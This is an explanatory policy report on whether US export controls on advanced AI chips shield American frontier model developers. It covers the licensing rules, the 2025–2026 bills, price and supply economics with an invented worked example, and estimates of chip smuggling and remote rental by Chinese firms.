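# Conditions attached to export-control protection of frontier AI developers

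## What export controls are and whom they protect

An export control forbids sending specified goods, software or technology abroad, or to foreign persons, without government permission. The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and sometimes of AI models, to foreign buyers, mainly in China. Chinese companies want the chips to build AI systems that compete with American ones, so keeping the chips from them may also help their American competitors. This raises the question of whether a company owes the public anything when the government holds back its foreign rivals.

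Some people think a protected developer owes nothing in return. Others would impose a transparency duty, which would require the company to disclose specified information to the public, the government or an independent reviewer. Others favor a public-interest duty, which would require the company to give the public something besides information, such as money, ownership, access or security. Still others reject the premise that export controls protect American firms, because they think the controls harm those firms more than they help them.

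Protection here means any advantage over foreign rivals, intended or not, that a developer gains from government restrictions. The advantage may be a longer lead (the time by which American models are ahead of comparable Chinese ones). It may also be what economists call rent, which is income or savings that a firm would not have without a restriction on competition or supply.

The possible beneficiaries are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their scarcest input is compute, the computing power that advanced chips supply. They need it for training, when a model learns from very large amounts of data, and for inference, when the trained model answers users. A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips has other ways to draw on American technology. It can rent chips in another country (remote access).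 It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. It can also train its own model on the outputs of another developer's model (distillation). A ban on shipping chips to China does not by itself prevent any of these, though all of them still require some compute.

### How a license works

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

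BIS first puts an item on a public list, with a code and a technical description. The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. BIS also uses performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to cover small chips that a buyer could install in large numbers.

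BIS then specifies the destinations and users for which the item needs a license. The regulations sort countries into groups, and group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A restriction can also apply to a company wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary may need a license for chips that will never enter China.

An exporter who wants to ship to such a customer applies to BIS, stating the type of goods, the quantity and who will use them. BIS reviews the application with other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can show a good reason to approve, while "case-by-case review" has no default outcome. BIS then grants the license, refuses it, or grants it with license conditions, which are requirements the exporter must meet to receive or keep the license. A condition might limit the quantity or require the exporter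 to check what the customer does with the chips.

The government can already attach conditions when it grants an export license, but they bind the exporter, because the exporter is the applicant. When BIS refuses Nvidia a license to sell chips in China, an American model developer may benefit without having applied for anything, so BIS has no license through which to impose a duty on the developer.

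However, a developer can itself be subject to export controls. BIS can require a license for a specified export by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, without public rulemaking. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export", which matters for AI laboratories that employ researchers from abroad.

### The main steps since 2022

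- October 2022: BIS required licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and for much of the equipment used to make such chips.
- October 2023: BIS redrew its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits. It also extended the requirement to companies with Chinese headquarters that operate elsewhere.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for certain advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later it had still issued no replacement, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, noted.
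- January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, a change that Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, sets against the earlier bipartisan consensus for restriction.
- May 31, 2026: BIS issued guidance that companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent still need a license for advanced chips, wherever they are.
- June 2026: The government used export controls against an American developer, in an order on Anthropic's models.
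- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to data centers that provide significant remote computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and a few months later it allowed them again. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the looser policy, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips because a ban would push China to develop its own. Whether or not he was right, model developers can't rely on export controls to protect them, since any benefit they gained from the April ban was gone by the end of the summer.

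The legal status of the controls has also been uncertain. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the press release abandoning the Diffusion Rule was a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect the finding to have little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

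### Three chip bills in the defense bill

Congress is now close to putting some of this policy into statute, which a press release could not undo. The provisions are in the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), this year's version of the bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. Because Congress passes such a bill every year, lawmakers add unrelated measures to it, and this one also contains a water resources act and a forest act.

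The US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, would let Congress block certain chip exports by joint resolution. BIS would have to send Congress each application to sell a covered chip to China or another listed country at least 30 days before approving it. The bill covers any data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more for total processing performance, along with some lower-scoring chips that are dense or have fast memory. In January 2026, a House committee passed a stricter version by 42 votes to 2, which kept the notice procedure for the H200 but prohibited selling those countries anything more powerful, including Nvidia's top line, Blackwell.

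The flat prohibition would probably do more than the notice. Mast's bill borrows its procedure from the law on arms sales, under which Congress has introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s. None has stopped a sale, Khawam writes, because the president can veto them. The notice does bring a sale into the open and make the administration defend it. The prohibition has since become narrower. According to Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, the December text bans Blackwell exports to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). McGuire added that it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access, which BIS had begun to do by regulation three weeks earlier.

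Mast's original bill would also exempt a "trusted United States person" from certain license requirements when it installs its own chips in countries that are not of concern. The likely candidates are large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In return, the company would have to meet security standards against theft and diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent, and submit to a yearly audit or attestation. These conditions concern the safekeeping of chips and would apply to a model developer only if it owned chips abroad and wanted the exemption.

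The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the Senate version would require advanced chips to have a location-tracking mechanism and exporters to notify the government if a product went astray or someone tampered with it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told congressional leaders in September that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would deter foreign customers.

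The MATCH Act would direct the Commerce and State departments to persuade allied countries to stop selling chip-manufacturing machines to chipmakers in adversary nations. If an ally declined, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's firms. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, the Dutch company that supplies lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December text is softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that manufacturers are now allowed to export to China.

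By mid-July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add all three measures to the defense bill, and Beijing had denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bill then stalled until after the November elections. In early December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signed off on the measures just before that hearing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A senior House Republican released the final text on December 8, and a House vote was possible that week.

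None of the three was law as of December 9, 2026. Congress looked likely to pass them within days, but it has dropped chip measures from a defense bill before. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the final text after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

### Chip sellers and model developers

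American AI companies have different interests in export controls, though arguments about the controls often treat them as a single group. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and they lose a customer whenever a license is refused. Khawam says the AI Overwatch Act would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars to them as new generations of chips appear. Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing power and sell access to models, and they compete with Chinese model developers. A rule that hurts Nvidia's sales in China may therefore help Anthropic, so a claim that export controls help or hurt American industry is not very informative unless it specifies which part of the industry.

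Chinese policy, as well as American rules, is holding down Nvidia's sales in China. BIS granted licenses for the H200 in May 2026, yet in the second quarter less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from H200 sales in China, Roll Call reported. Beijing had earlier told its technology companies to pause their orders, apparently to shelter Chinese chipmakers and to bargain for better terms. Sacks and those who agree with him argue that strict American controls shelter the same chipmakers, including Huawei and Cambricon, by keeping Nvidia out of their home market. If so, the controls protect both American model developers and the Chinese chip designers that might one day supply those developers' rivals.

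The lobbying only partly follows commercial interest. Anthropic has favored restrictions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." But OpenAI and Google belong to the trade association that sent Congress a letter asking it to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. The association has many members, including Nvidia, so the letter is weak evidence of what any one of them wants. Google is also hard to place on either side. It trains frontier models, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power, so it can lose a cloud customer under the same rule that slows down a rival.

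The government presents the controls as a national security measure, not as help for any business. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) said it aimed to keep sensitive technologies from being "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security." Supporters of the AI Overwatch Act make a similar argument. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. On this account, any benefit to Anthropic or OpenAI is a side effect.

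Mast's original bill complicates that account somewhat. Before approving a sale to China, BIS would have to certify that the customer will not support the Chinese military or intelligence services, which is plainly a security test. It would also have to certify that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers or erode the American advantage in total installed computing power. There are security reasons for both conditions, but guaranteeing American buyers priority for a scarce input also benefits them commercially, and frontier developers are among the largest of those buyers. The bill would require nothing of the developers in return.

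## How chip controls help American model developers

Keeping AI chips out of China can help American model developers in three ways. They may get more chips, or cheaper ones, because Chinese buyers have stopped bidding for a limited supply. Their Chinese rivals may have less compute for training models and serving users. If those rivals fall further behind, American developers have longer to sell a better model before a cheap equivalent appears. Each benefit depends on conditions that hold only some of the time, and most of what developers save on cheaper chips is money lost by the American companies that sell them.

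### More and cheaper chips at home

Shutting out some buyers lowers the price of a product only if production is roughly fixed. Production of advanced AI chips is nearly fixed in the short run. In its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, which some analysts expected to remain a bottleneck through 2028.

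The figures in this example are invented. Suppose chipmakers can supply exactly 10 million chips a year, whatever the price. At a price of p thousand dollars, American buyers want 12 − 0.2p million chips and Chinese buyers want 3 − 0.05p million. Total demand is 15 − 0.25p million, which equals supply when p is 20, so each chip sells for $20,000. If the government then bars sales to China, the price has to fall until Americans want all 10 million chips. 12 − 0.2p equals 10 when p is 10, so the new price is $10,000.

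| Invented figures | With Chinese buyers | Without Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| American purchases | 8 million | 10 million |
| Chinese purchases | 2 million | 0 |
| Sellers' revenue | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| American buyers' surplus | $160 billion | $250 billion |

Buyers' surplus is what the chips are worth to their buyers minus what the buyers pay. American demand falls to zero at $60,000, so the surplus is the area of a triangle: half of $40,000 times 8 million chips before the ban, and half of $50,000 times 10 million chips after it.

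American buyers gain $90 billion. They save $10,000 on each of the 8 million chips they would have bought anyway, or $80 billion in total, and gain another $10 billion from the 2 million extra chips. Sellers lose $100 billion, so the country is $10 billion worse off before any security benefit. This is because Chinese buyers paid $40 billion for those 2 million chips, which are worth only about $30 billion to the Americans who get them instead. The security benefit might well exceed $10 billion, but the ban's main effect here is to move money from chip sellers to chip buyers.

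The example treats every seller as American, but foreign shareholders and suppliers would bear some of the loss. Model developers also wouldn't receive the whole $90 billion, because many of the buyers are cloud companies. A developer that rents compute from a cloud company gains only if that company lowers its prices or has more compute to offer.

Sellers also do not always raise prices enough to end a shortage. Suppose they keep the price at $10,000, and Americans want 10 million chips and Chinese buyers 2.5 million, but the supply is only 10 million. If sellers fill the same fraction of every order, Americans get 8 million and Chinese buyers 2 million. A ban on sales to China would give Americans all 10 million at the same price, and the sellers would lose nothing. The real market has at times looked more like this. Customers had booked out Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2024, according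 to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In such a market, a ban shortens American developers' wait for chips and costs Nvidia much less than the value of its sales to China.

If supply can instead expand at constant cost, chipmakers can fill every order at $20,000 per chip. Without Chinese buyers, they make 2 million fewer chips, but the price stays at $20,000 and Americans still buy 8 million. American developers then benefit only from weaker rivals, not from cheaper chips. Actual supply is somewhere between the two cases and is more flexible over five years than over one, so any price advantage from a ban should shrink as manufacturers adjust their plans.

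### Whether Chinese sales displace American ones

All of this assumes that a chip sold in China could otherwise have gone to an American. Thomas Howell, a trade attorney writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disputes that in *Export Controls*. He compares the H200 with Vera Rubin, a newer Nvidia line intended for American customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia, makes the H200 with an older process and packages it differently, and the two products use different generations of memory. He concludes that there is no practical way to shift production from one to the other, so refusing a license for the H200 would not increase production of Vera Rubin.

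AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) takes the opposing view that more exports could leave American AI companies with fewer chips, because they have been short of chips and compete for them with companies abroad. But the article does not trace the shortage to particular production lines, and Howell's argument is strongest on that point.

Howell is probably right about the short run, because a factory set up for one chip can't switch to another in a few weeks. But Howell also writes that Nvidia is giving priority to capacity for its newer chips, which would hardly be necessary if they shared no capacity with the H200. And Vera Rubin will require TSMC to expand its packaging capacity, so over a year or two TSMC can presumably choose which kind to build. A simpler objection is that an H200 sold to China is unavailable to an American buyer content with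 an older chip. Displacement would be more direct still if the government allowed Blackwell sales to China, since Chinese orders would compete for the same chips that American companies want.

A ban on selling chips to China does little for American data centers while power is their limit, because extra chips are useful only to a buyer that can run them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes two executives who discussed this limit in October 2025. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company had not really been short of processors in recent years, adding, "We were short the space or the power." Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, also named power as the possible bottleneck, but thought chips might become the bottleneck at some point.

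A ban also frees only the chips that China would otherwise have bought, and Beijing has been limiting those purchases itself. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt. Even at that quarter's pace, Nvidia would have sold less than $10 billion a year in a Chinese AI market that Jensen Huang has put at $50 billion. Beijing's restrictions account for part of the gap, and the chips they kept China from buying would have been available to American developers whatever BIS did.

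### Less compute for Chinese rivals

An American developer can gain from a chip ban without getting more chips itself if its Chinese competitors depend on American hardware. They did when AI Frontiers published its article in December 2025. Chinese developers had used American chips to train 100 of 103 models they created the year before.

This dependence gives the ban force only as long as Chinese companies cannot make good substitutes. The same article put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 805,000, well short of Chinese demand, and noted that Huawei's published plans included no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Analysts expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also controls. Chinese chips were also less reliable than Nvidia's, mainly because their software was less mature, and this made training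 on them slower and more expensive. These estimates and forecasts are a year old, and Huawei has a strong incentive to beat them.

The ban must also reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use, which smuggling and renting chips abroad may prevent. Their progress must also be limited by compute. A laboratory that can approach the frontier by distilling an American model or finding a more efficient training method loses less from a chip shortage than one that has to discover everything by trial and error.

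A Chinese company that runs its model on its own servers needs more chips as it gains users, so a shortage limits how many customers it can take from an American developer. However, the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have to serve anyone, because its users supply the hardware. AI Frontiers observed that many users of open Chinese models were Western companies running them on American chips, which no rule on exports to China affects. Once such a model exists, chip controls can't keep it off the market and can only delay the next one or make it worse.

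### A longer lead

Training a frontier model is expensive, and a developer has to recover the money before a competitor offers something similar for less. If chip controls delay a Chinese competitor by some months, the American developer can charge more or win more customers in that time. Investors who expect this may also put more money into the next model, which could lengthen the lead again.

The lead is worth much only if customers care about having the best model. A company automating difficult programming work may care a great deal, while one sorting customer emails may be happy with a free model from last year. AI Frontiers suggests that many businesses and governments prefer open models because they are more private and easier to customize. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open model family, and an American lead in closed models would not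 necessarily win those users back.

For chip controls to help an American developer much, its closest competitor also has to be Chinese. If OpenAI and Google have models as good as Anthropic's, they limit what Anthropic can charge, however far behind Chinese developers are. Much of the benefit would then go to customers, or into a spending race among the three companies. Developers whose closest competitor is a cheap Chinese model have more to gain, which probably describes American developers of open-weight models better than it describes Anthropic.

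Chip controls can help a developer raise money only if investors believe the restriction will last, and the short-lived H20 ban gave them little reason to. The case that controls help developers through prices or fundraising rests mostly on reasoning, because it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from everything else that has happened to AI companies since 2022.

Some people in the Trump administration have held that the United States helps American AI by exporting chips, not by withholding them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, put it as "Winning the AI race = market share." On this view, countries that build on American chips will go on to use American models and applications, much as countries that bought Huawei's 5G equipment became tied to Huawei. AI Frontiers answers that the comparison fails because Huawei's 5G equipment requires Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia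 chip will run anyone's model. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order promoting exports of American AI technology, has acknowledged the problem, warning that the United States could help build data centers abroad that end up running Chinese models. This seems a serious weakness in the argument that exporting chips helps model developers. The argument works better for Nvidia, because its software ties customers to its chips.

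### What chip sellers lose

The best evidence on the cost to sellers concerns an older kind of export control. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its lists of restricted companies. They matched the lists against a commercial database of suppliers and customers, and found 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which a listing affected one of 156 American suppliers.

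For each case they estimated how the supplier's share price would normally have moved with the rest of the market, and compared this with its actual movement around the announcement. Over the following 20 days the shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than expected, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier. Multiplying this by the number of suppliers gives the headline figure of $130 billion.

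Crosignani and colleagues also compared the suppliers with similar American exporters to China for three years before and after a listing. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. They dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, apparently because they feared these customers would pass goods on to restricted ones. They did not find new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

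In the worked example, by contrast, Americans buy every chip that China cannot. The difference may arise because most of the companies sold electronics and industrial machinery, and their American customers could presumably already buy all they wanted, while Nvidia has had more orders than chips for much of the AI boom. The $130 billion is therefore not an estimate of what the AI chip controls have cost. It also covers only the losses of suppliers' shareholders, without subtracting any gains to American buyers or competitors.

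The study also found that the restricted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Supplier counts do not measure the quality of the replacements, which is the main issue for AI chips. Still, the finding somewhat supports Huang's argument that bans build up Chinese competitors.

A chip company's potential loss from export controls depends on its sales in China. In 2024 China accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue and 24 percent of AMD's, according to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. These shares already reflect two years of controls and might have been higher without them. The forum, a think tank that favors narrow controls, argues that chip companies need worldwide revenue to pay for the next generation of chips. If so, the controls could eventually hurt developers too,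 by slowing improvement in the chips they buy. This risk seems small while American demand exceeds supply, but it would grow if that demand weakened.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Congress considered writing the first route into law. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for data-center chips. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it with senators from both parties, including Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton.

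Under the bill, a company applying for a license to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern would have had to certify the following:

- It had announced the planned sale publicly and given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips instead. Any American who did so, and took material steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, would have preference.
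- It had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relied on a substantially similar production process or supply.
- It could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months.
- It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

Without the certification, BIS would have had to refuse the license. The second item makes the disputed question of displacement a legal test. If Howell is right that the supply chains are separate, a backlog of Vera Rubin orders would not by itself have blocked a sale of H200s.

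The effect on developers would have depended on Nvidia's prices. In the worked example, if chips sell for $20,000, every American willing to pay that already has one, so nobody would use the right of first refusal and the Chinese sales would go ahead. At $10,000, there is a queue of Americans, and the bill would have sent them the Chinese buyers' 2 million chips. But a seller that wanted to keep its Chinese customers could have raised prices to end the queue, and American developers would then have paid more. Brookings expected prices to fall instead, because Chinese buyers would offer less for chips that an American could claim at the last minute. It also objected that "backlog" was vague, since it depended on what counts as a standard delivery time, and that regulators could easily second-guess a company's forecast in hindsight.

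The bill's text did not favor startups and universities, although supporters said it would help these buyers, who were last in line for chips. It barred officials from choosing among American buyers, so Nvidia could have filled the largest orders first. The American Action Forum adds that smaller buyers mostly lack the money for advanced chips, and that priority over Chinese buyers would not solve this.

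Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that it did too, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. Anthropic was the frontier developer among the backers. Google and Meta had taken no position by mid-November, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

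The backers may have wanted the bill's license exemption for "trusted" American companies rather than priority in buying chips. The exemption was much the same as the one in Mast's later bill, and investingLive (2025) reported that the backers favored it. Microsoft had also told investors two weeks earlier that chips were not its main shortage. Its support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that Chinese sales were depriving it of chips.

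Nvidia objected that the GAIN AI Act would needlessly interfere with the market, and some officials pointed out that the Commerce Department could already enforce export controls without it (The Decoder, *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*). In September 2025, David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it (Akin, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025). The Senate passed it anyway in October, in a package of defense bill amendments that senators considered noncontroversial (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Neither the House version of the defense bill nor the final text included it.

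Banks's office says its core principles survived in the H200 policy of January 2026, which allows sales only if American supply is adequate. Banks then sponsored the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, under which the Commerce Department, rather than the seller, would certify the supply. The provisions his office listed in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) do not include a right of first refusal.

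## How large the protection is

American AI developers have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors. Their best models are some months ahead, but in parts of the market the American developers have no visible advantage. How large the protection looks therefore depends on whether one measures computing power, model capability or success with customers.

### China's computing power

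The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, according to Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 article in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The American figure presumably includes chips that Taiwanese factories make for American companies.

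The sevenfold gap in compute probably overstates what export controls have achieved. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 percent of the level of American investment, so the United States is spending five to seven times as much. That is close to the ratio in compute, so Chinese companies might have much less compute even if they could buy any chip they wanted. But some of them presumably spend less because they can't get the chips, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the controls.

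### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI. The report estimates the smuggled computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is as many operations per second as one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, can perform.

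Epoch estimated chip smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

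At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it arrived at about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the first.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The newsletter ChinaTalk reached a fairly similar total of 452,000, but its estimate and Epoch's count of dealers both drew on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security. The two totals therefore agree partly because they share assumptions.

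Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this gap as consistent with smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That figure measures electrical power, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so it does not convert precisely into H100-equivalents. Both findings suggest that smuggling is large, but neither narrows Epoch's range much.

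A ban that leaks can still give American developers a large cost advantage. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that in November 2026, dealers in China were openly offering servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. In April, Epoch had put the usual markup at 1.5 to 2 times. The dealers' prices are asking prices, and buyers may pay less. But if a Chinese developer has to pay close to five times the American price for an additional server, the ban still makes expansion much harder.

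### Rented chips

Chinese developers have had a cheaper option, renting the chips abroad. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), explains that this was mostly legal because American rules covered the movement of chips. A Chinese company could usually send work over the internet, legally, to a Southeast Asian data center that had bought its chips lawfully. Data-center professionals said many Chinese AI companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home, since running them takes less computing power.

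The British cloud company Nscale has about $3 billion in compute-leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is due to get access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia.

Research by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, indicates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article. The true share could be quite different, because cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore estimates a maximum and a minimum for the number of chips Chinese companies rent. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022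 through 2025, and the maximum is the roughly 9 million of these that were available to rent. Rentals confirmed by journalists suggest a minimum of about 670,000. The actual number is probably much closer to the minimum, since reaching the maximum would require Chinese companies to have rented every available chip.

The two central estimates are that a quarter of Chinese compute is rented and that a third of the remaining three-quarters is smuggled, which would mean each route supplies a quarter of the total. Closing both routes would leave Chinese companies with about half as much compute. The estimates cover slightly different periods and either could be far off, but on these numbers enforcement matters as much to American developers as the technical limits that BIS sets.

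### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The Trump administration turned its attention to chip rental after Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot had trained the model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent such chips. In November BIS issued a rule that it said officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted.

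Under the rule, a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's 6,000 newer chips in Indonesia would be far above it.

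Morrison Foerster points to several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid. An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among data centers that function as one system. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later turns them over to Chinese ones. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

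A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, which could matter a good deal to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

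The rule has some gaps. It regulates the supply of chips but not their rental, so it depends on what a chip supplier knows about its customer's customers. An operator that already owns its chips and fails to get a license faces "future export restrictions", which is a weak threat if the operator has no plans to expand. Chinese companies can also still rent below the threshold from many unconnected data centers.

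Chinese companies may also be able to rent computing power in the United States, because chips sold to data centers there are not exported. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage them to do this. That would work against the rule's aim of denying them computing power, though the government could monitor American data centers more easily than foreign ones.

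The Remote Access Security Act would close both gaps by treating remote access as an export. BIS could then require a license for the rental, wherever the chips are, and cloud companies would have to check who their customers and end users were. Companies that failed to comply could face civil or criminal penalties. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version. The Senate had not passed it by early December, although the defense bill may bring in a similar licensing requirement.

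The act would restrict nothing until BIS wrote the regulations, but passing it would give BIS clearer authority than it has now. Morrison Foerster considers some of the November rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and a data center that wanted to keep its Chinese customers would have reason to contest them.

### Licensed chips

Chinese companies can also buy some advanced chips openly. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* reports that the Commerce Department has approved shipments of nearly 900,000 of them to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, based on licensing records that a House committee released in November. If all of these were H200s, which perform about as many operations per second as H100s, they would provide more computing power than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

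However, deliveries have been much smaller than the licensed total. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter before it halted shipments, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Beijing has discouraged the purchases, so the licensed total shows how much the US government was willing to allow but is a poor measure of what Chinese developers received.

### The gap between models

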